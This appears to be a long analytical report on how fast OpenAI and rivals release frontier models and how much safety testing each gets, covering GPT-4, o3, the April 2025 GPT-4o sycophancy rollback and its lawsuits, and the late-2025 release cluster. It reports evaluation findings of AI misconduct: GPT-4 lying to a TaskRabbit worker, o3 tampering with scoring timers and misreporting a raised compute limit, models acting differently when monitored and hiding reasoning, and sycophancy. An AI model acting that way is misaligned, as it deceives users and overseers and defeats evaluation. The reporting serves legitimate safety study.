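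SwiftAlerts describes the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI as consistent with a loop in which each company uses its current model to build the next. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, write training and evaluation software with Claude Code. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same acceleration. Competition also gives every company a reason to release as soon as it can.

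The record since SwiftAlerts wrote is mixed. Agents took on far more of the research between February and August 2026, yet the intervals between OpenAI's main models did not shrink. One reason may be that OpenAI paused some training in August after a security incident, which could have delayed its autumn releases. The agents' effect may also appear first in the number of cheaper models, which did rise, or in the size of improvements such as GPT-6 Astra's, which intervals do not measure.

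## GPT-4 and o3: from six months of safety testing to days

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Two years later, just before the release of the reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days for testing. OpenAI shortened its testing by less than those two figures suggest, because they measure different things.

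### The months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, between 195 and 225 days before releasing it. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought this had probably influenced the risks they looked for.

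The testing went in rounds. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, the experts probed them, engineers added safeguards, and the experts tried again. OpenAI retrained the model on the experts' findings and used them to help decide which automated tests to build. Those tests let OpenAI compare successive versions quickly.

Some tests took a lot of preparation. One expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a chemical supplier's catalog, and had it look for purchasable substitutes for a leukemia drug. It found some, and the expert bought one. OpenAI warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

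In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing. An early attempt was a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then checked whether it could replicate on its own, gather resources and avoid being shut down. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating. In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot.

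ARC reached this conclusion without testing the final model, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further on a specific task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to do both before anyone could judge the released model reliably. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the release version on March 10, 2023, four days before launch. It had tested several similar versions earlier, and most of the six months of testing was on those versions.

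OpenAI still applied lessons from ChatGPT to GPT-4, which came out only 104 days later. It used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to train GPT-4 to make fewer false statements, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on an internal test of avoiding them.

OpenAI also wanted to avoid speeding up a race between developers, which it feared would lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on GPT-4. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race further, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

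### What the Financial Times reported about o3

On April 11, 2025, five days before o3's release, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate models, with less thorough tests and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week.

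One person involved in testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." A person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing (Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays both accounts). If that is right, a test of a week or two would have missed them. Testers in 2025 knew more about what to look for, since they could rerun tests that didn't exist in 2022. Those tests help find known dangers, but are much less useful for finding a capability that no earlier model had.

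The report also described two shortcuts. OpenAI had committed to checking how dangerous a model could become if someone customized it, for example by fine-tuning it on biological data. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older, less capable models, and its safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. Testers were also evaluating checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model other than the one tested.

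In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) partly addressed both points. It had trained "helpful-only" versions of the models to answer even unsafe requests, so that testers could see abilities that the public models' refusals would hide. This is a form of custom training, but it doesn't show how much a model could learn from specialized data. OpenAI also ran automated tests throughout training and on the versions it was about to release. It gave outside testers both early checkpoints and these release candidates, but METR evaluated only earlier checkpoints.

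OpenAI had some version of o3 to study for nearly four months, because it announced the model long before releasing it. The "just days" of testing probably refers to the time people had with recent versions, while GPT-4's six months covers all versions. If only time with the final version is counted, GPT-4 did no better. The main evidence that testing really declined is that people involved in it described it as less thorough, and that OpenAI defended the faster pace instead of denying it.

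Windows Central also recalled a 2024 report that the safety team had little time to test GPT-4o before its launch and that OpenAI had sent out launch party invitations before the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said.

### OpenAI's reply and its new framework

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced them. It also said that no rule required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practices and documented its methods openly.

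On April 15, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that made the faster schedule part of the policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up with "this faster cadence".

The framework has two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that every covered model goes through. Each has a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. "Deep dives" are slower and can include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organizations. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and can conclude that the model is below or above the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI will also involve outside evaluators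 if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and they are "available and feasible".

This puts slow, expensive work where it seems most needed, which is a sensible use of a limited number of experts. But if an automated test misses a capability, the advisory group may have no reason to order the deep dive that would have found it. OpenAI plans to guard against this with periodic deep dives that check whether the automated tests still measure the right things. When models come out every two months, several may depend on the same check.

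Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's o3 system card noted that its long-form questions on biological threats were reaching saturation, meaning models scored so well that the results no longer distinguished between them. It also reported that several tests showed OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Good new tests were most needed at this point, and experts need time to write them.

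Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) contrasted the Financial Times report from four days earlier with OpenAI's claim that automated tests could keep up.

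### Which tests can go faster

Automated benchmarks are the easiest tests to speed up. To measure o3's hacking skills, OpenAI ran each of more than 100 security challenges 16 times. With enough computers, all the runs can happen at once. The slow part comes beforehand, when people write the questions, check the grading and measure how well experts do. For one test on laboratory protocols, OpenAI had 19 PhD scientists answer the questions. It can compare each new model with their scores until models get nearly every question right.

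Long agent tasks, in which a model works by itself for hours with tools such as a code editor, can also run in parallel, but reading the records afterwards takes longer. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one task, making a program run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by replacing the timer so that the program appeared to take almost no time. METR counted these attempts as failures, but a tester who looked only at the scores would have counted them as successes. If a person needs 20 minutes to read each record, 600 records take 200 hours, or a week for five people. AI can help with the reading, but a person then has to check its work.

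As models improve, the tasks used to test them must get longer. METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A test of shorter tasks would soon be too easy for o3's successors.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools and surrounding software (a "scaffold"), or with further training. It is hard to speed up because each attempt depends on the one before. Testers see where the model failed, change the setup and run it again. If a round takes three days, they can complete two rounds in a week, five in 15 days and 60 in six months. Stopping early makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. METR said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and expected that more effort would raise the scores (quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it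 had relatively little time to test the company's*).

Nobody knows in advance how long red-teaming will take to find an unknown fault. If a team finds a particular fault at random times, once every 60 days on average, its chance of finding it is 95% in 180 days, 22% in 15 days and 11% in a week. Eight such teams working separately for a week would have a 61% chance between them. More people can therefore make up for much of the lost time, but only if a company can find them and they don't all try the same things.

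Better safeguards also make red-teaming slower. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how long its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers therefore need more time to learn how well stronger safeguards hold.

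Studies with human participants are the hardest to shorten. To find out whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them the model and wait while they do the work. Hiring more staff doesn't make the experiments go faster. The study also can't start until a good enough version of the model exists, and the company may have released another by the time the study ends.

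A company that releases a model every two months can still test each one for longer than that. It could hold every model for six months and test several at once. At OpenAI's recent average interval of 58 days, it would always have about three main models in testing and would need roughly three times as many testers. Customers would still get a new model every 58 days, but each would be six months old. A rival that tested for two weeks, however, could sell equally advanced technology more than five months sooner.

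### How long outside testers have had

Across the industry, outside evaluators' access to models before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Timing and version tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 14, 2023 | More than 50 experts | From August 2022, on successive versions |
| GPT-4, Mar 14, 2023 | ARC | Several early versions, never the final one |
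| o1, Dec 5, 2024 (in the API Dec 17) | US and UK government institutes | First findings shared with OpenAI before release |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 27, 2025 | METR | Access one week before release, to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, Apr 16, 2025 | METR | 15 days, on earlier checkpoints |
| o3, Apr 16, 2025 | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | Early access; OpenAI's card gives no number of days |
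| GPT-6 Astra, Sep 3, 2026 | UK institute | Published findings 90 days after release |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Nov 9, 2026 | UK institute | Tested a pre-release version; published findings 23 days after release |

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the o1 evaluation, which covered biology, cybersecurity and software development. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 on preliminary tests and placed the model somewhere between GPT-4o and o1. METR had twice as long to test o3, so its testing time did not shrink with every release.

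The o3 evaluations produced useful results. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave o3 and o4-mini a training job with a limit of 100 computing credits and told them not to change it. The agent raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Pattern Labs, a security firm, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. But METR warned that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances, and that stronger ones may require testing during development and checks for sandbagging, where a model hides its full abilities.

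By 2026 outside review also took other forms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own initiative. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers expected better terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators. In the same year, the US government asked for some models to be tested before general release.

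Outside testers can also be unavailable when companies need them. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume. During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. AISI may have tested some of these models earlier, but the companies did not wait for the paused tests to resume.

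### The European code

Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to give evaluation teams, including outside ones, enough time to design, run and analyze their tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, about half of OpenAI's recent average interval between main models. METR's 15 days with o3 and its week with GPT-4.5 would both have fallen short.

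Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, though they can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. During development, they may use automated tests that don't have to meet the full standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the full tests must also use the best available elicitation methods, which should match what a real attacker could do.

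The code requires independent outside evaluators unless a company can't find a qualified one or its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The second exception could cover many point releases. It would be easier to claim for GPT-5.1, which scored no higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, than for GPT-5.2, which scored higher. The exception saves testers from repeating work, but it also gives companies a reason to describe a new model as only slightly different from an earlier one.

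Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the underlying rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The rules therefore did not yet apply when o3 was released, and the Commission has had only a few months to enforce them.

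### Models that recognize tests

Even a four-week test might miss some dangers, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model will behave as its developers intend. The institute also found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

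Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked for signs of such changes in its own tests of Mythos 5.2, with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of test conversations, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not estimated how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. Readers therefore can't tell how much to discount the model's good results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

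Testers often look for test awareness in the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and that evidence is getting weaker. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed this only with problems that would take up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

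If a model completes a hard hacking task, it has the skill, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Testers can check this by comparing its behavior in more and less realistic versions of the same situation, but these take time to build and run. With only a few days, testers are more likely to reuse existing scenarios, which a model may find easier to recognize as tests.

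This is also one of the better arguments for releasing models gradually. Ordinary use is not a test, so it can reveal behavior that a model doesn't show in an evaluation, as happened inside OpenAI in 2026. METR made a similar point about o3 after the model was public, saying that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

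## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault withdrawn in days

On April 24, 2025, eight days after releasing o3, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them and agreed with them too much, a fault that researchers call sycophancy and that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days. It took months to measure a slower harm, in which some people came to depend on ChatGPT or lost touch with reality while using it.

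### From release to explanation

OpenAI explained the episode twice, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Judged the model's behavior unacceptable and, late that night, changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
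| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Published the first explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | Published the second explanation |

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Users complained right away. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which was more worrying than flattery.

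### How training produced the flattery

Late in training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its responses, and adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations.

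OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.95. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.51. Now suppose three changes each reduce the primary signal's share by ten percentage points. With any one change, the honest answer still wins, by 0.71 to about 0.57, so engineers who tested each change separately would see no problem. With all three, the primary signal counts for half, and the flattering answer wins by about 0.68 to 0.65.

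OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback. People rate an answer soon after reading it, usually before they can find out whether its advice was bad.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas here the user was the person at risk. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

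OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. These tests were poor protection against flattery because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users were pleased, so a model that learned to flatter would do well on both.

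OpenAI had expert testers try the model by hand, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over its testers' judgment, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

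The missing test was within reach. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its release process in several ways:

- Problems of behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only a tester's judgment and the A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
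- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Willison (2025) had found the first explanation thin, but he compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### The case for fast cycles

The episode supports the argument for releasing models often and learning from their use. Anyone could see the fault in a single reply. OpenAI could reverse the update because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and still had the earlier version. The incident-analysis time was five days for the first account and eight for the full one. GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, came out 97 days after the full account, which left time to apply the lesson. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

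Longer testing might not have helped, since another month of the same automated tests would probably have produced the same good scores. OpenAI similarly wrote that real use helps it find subtle changes that its evaluations miss. But its own testers had noticed something wrong before the public release, so public use mainly added enough evidence to outweigh the metrics.

The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman had written that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 101 days after the rollback began.

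### Earlier signs of a slower harm

In March 2025, weeks before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

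OpenAI had met this risk before. In 2020, its models powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some users became deeply dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account weakens the claim that OpenAI could have learned about this danger only through wide release.

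In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use it more.

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. By November the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can't estimate from these cases how often such crises happen, but the cases show harms that OpenAI could not detect from thumbs-up ratings.

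### What OpenAI measured in October

On October 27, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave its first estimates of how many users show signs of crisis or dependence. The last column applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had at about that time.

| Sign in conversations | Share of users in a given week | Approximate number |
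|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The figures count people who showed signs of distress, many of whom would have been in crisis even without ChatGPT, so they don't measure how many people it harmed. OpenAI had not been looking for distress in the spring, so it had no figure from that time to show whether the sycophantic versions made matters worse.

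OpenAI published new test results the same day. It had updated GPT-5 on October 3, 57 days after the model's release, and it scored the August and October versions on the same deliberately difficult conversations. On mental health, 27% of the August version's responses met OpenAI's standard, compared with 93% of the October version's. On emotional reliance, the share rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. GPT-5 was therefore an improvement on GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it before it had the tests that showed how much was still wrong.

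OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its baseline safety testing for every new model, 178 days after acknowledging that its work on the subject was not part of the release process. More than 170 clinicians helped with the research by writing ideal answers and rating responses. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which is one reason such tests take longer to build than a mathematics benchmark.

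Long conversations remained difficult. A team from Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, but said GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI reported progress on this in October, but in 2026 it still described recognizing "risk that only becomes clear over time" as a difficult, long-term challenge.

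### Losing GPT-4o

Some users had become so attached to GPT-4o that withdrawing it also caused distress. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. Over 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, The Free Press Journal reported. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users.

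These complaints pushed OpenAI away from the lesson of April. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had won. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

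OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move people to safer models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) described users mourning AI friends and a petition with almost 21,000 signatures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to recreate the model themselves.

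### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other families followed. In a November petition, plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through constant availability, memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases together. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the families, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o.

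Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

By December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The families say it is a product with a defective design.

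One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at age 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations that turned to suicide in late March. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so he was presumably using a later model. If the family is right, the danger continued after GPT-4o's removal.

### Faults that show in days and faults that show in months

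The April flattery was easy to catch because it appeared in individual replies, affected many people at once and annoyed them enough to complain. Users could also compare the model with the version from a week earlier. Dependence and delusion are harder to notice because they build up over many conversations, each of which may seem harmless. They affect a small share of users, who may enjoy the conversations and rate them highly. Outsiders rarely see the evidence until a family, a journalist or a court obtains the chat records.

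An A/B test can detect a rare harm if enough people take part. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week and an update raises this by half. In two groups of 10,000 people, OpenAI would expect about 7 cases in one and 10 or 11 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, it would need about 110,000 people in each group. With 500 million weekly users, OpenAI could have run such a trial, but it had no system for detecting these signs. A two-week trial would also miss the harm if it took three months to develop, however many people took part.

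The number of OpenAI's main models that came out before the harm was understood depends on what counts as understanding it.

| Stage | Date | Days since April 24, 2025 | Main models released since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI explains the flattery | May 2, 2025 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenAI publishes its first figures on users in crisis | October 27, 2025 | 186 | 1 |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 | 295 | 4 |
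| Families' lawsuits still under way | December 1, 2026 | 586 | 9 |

The October figures are the earliest reasonable point, since OpenAI could not know the scale of the problem before measuring it. Three major releases, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, came between the March emails and those figures.

A short release interval helps a company catch a fault like the April flattery. Once someone has identified a harm that develops slowly, frequent updates also help the company reduce it, as the October improvement to GPT-5 showed. But they do not make the harm appear sooner, and they can make its cause harder to find. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for about four months, until March 11, 2026. A study that needed a month to recruit people, three months to follow them and a month to analyze the results would have finished after OpenAI removed the model.

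## Four frontier releases in 25 days, November and December 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 13, 2025, and replaced it with GPT-5.2 28 days later. In between, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Google and Anthropic each released a new flagship model. Counting GPT-5.2, that made four frontier releases in 25 days. Reporters followed these weeks closely because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal emergency in response to Google's model.

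| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 13 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| November 17 | xAI releases Grok 4.1 |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| November 24 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 1 | Altman declares a "code red" |
| December 9 | Reported target date for GPT-5.2 |
| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

### The "code red"

Gemini 3 Pro led most of the rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 led in programming. ChatGPT's traffic was reportedly falling. On December 1, Altman sent staff a memo asking for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025).

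To free staff and computing power, Altman postponed OpenAI's plans for advertising, its personal assistant Pulse, and AI agents for health care and shopping. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he did not plan to cancel them. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he also wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. The article described the change as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of long-range goals such as artificial general intelligence.

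None of these reports lists safety work among the postponed projects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI would now focus on making ChatGPT more capable, growing, widening access and making it feel "even more intuitive and personal". Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its first figures on users who might be emotionally attached to ChatGPT, so the last goal carried a known risk.

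OpenAI did hold back one product to protect users. It moved an "adult mode" planned for December to the first quarter of 2026 because it was still learning to identify teenagers without misidentifying adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

### Whether OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release forward under competitive pressure, according to a Verge report quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Some employees reportedly asked for a later date so that they could improve the model further, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. That request was not necessarily for more safety testing.

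Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the company had rushed GPT-5.2. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months and develops several models at once. Business customers including Harvey, Notion and Box had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so, as Kahn pointed out, OpenAI must have finished it before Altman's memo.

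Both accounts can be true, because a company can still choose when to stop improving a finished model. If OpenAI had waited until between December 18 and the end of the month, the interval after GPT-5.1 would have been 35 to 48 days instead of 28. On this evidence, competition shortened a project of many months by one to three weeks.

The customer trials also show how little OpenAI could have learned from GPT-5.1 before finishing GPT-5.2. If "several weeks" means at least three, customers had GPT-5.2 by November 20, a week after the public got GPT-5.1. OpenAI had already done most of the training by then, though it could still have adjusted GPT-5.2 in response to complaints about GPT-5.1.

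### The safety documents

According to Platformer, the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.2 described better responses to prompts about suicide, self-harm and mental health, and fewer cases in which ChatGPT wrongly refused to answer. Platformer also reported that users in Altman's recent question sessions were more upset about excessive refusals than about safety problems. On the day of the release, a family sued OpenAI over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the killer's delusions.

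xAI, Google and Anthropic likewise published safety documents with their models. Publishing on release day is better than publishing weeks later, but it gives outsiders no chance to object before the public has the model. During this run they also had little time afterward. An independent researcher had one day with the Grok 4.1 document before Gemini 3 Pro came out, six days with Google's before Opus 4.5, and 17 with Anthropic's before GPT-5.2.

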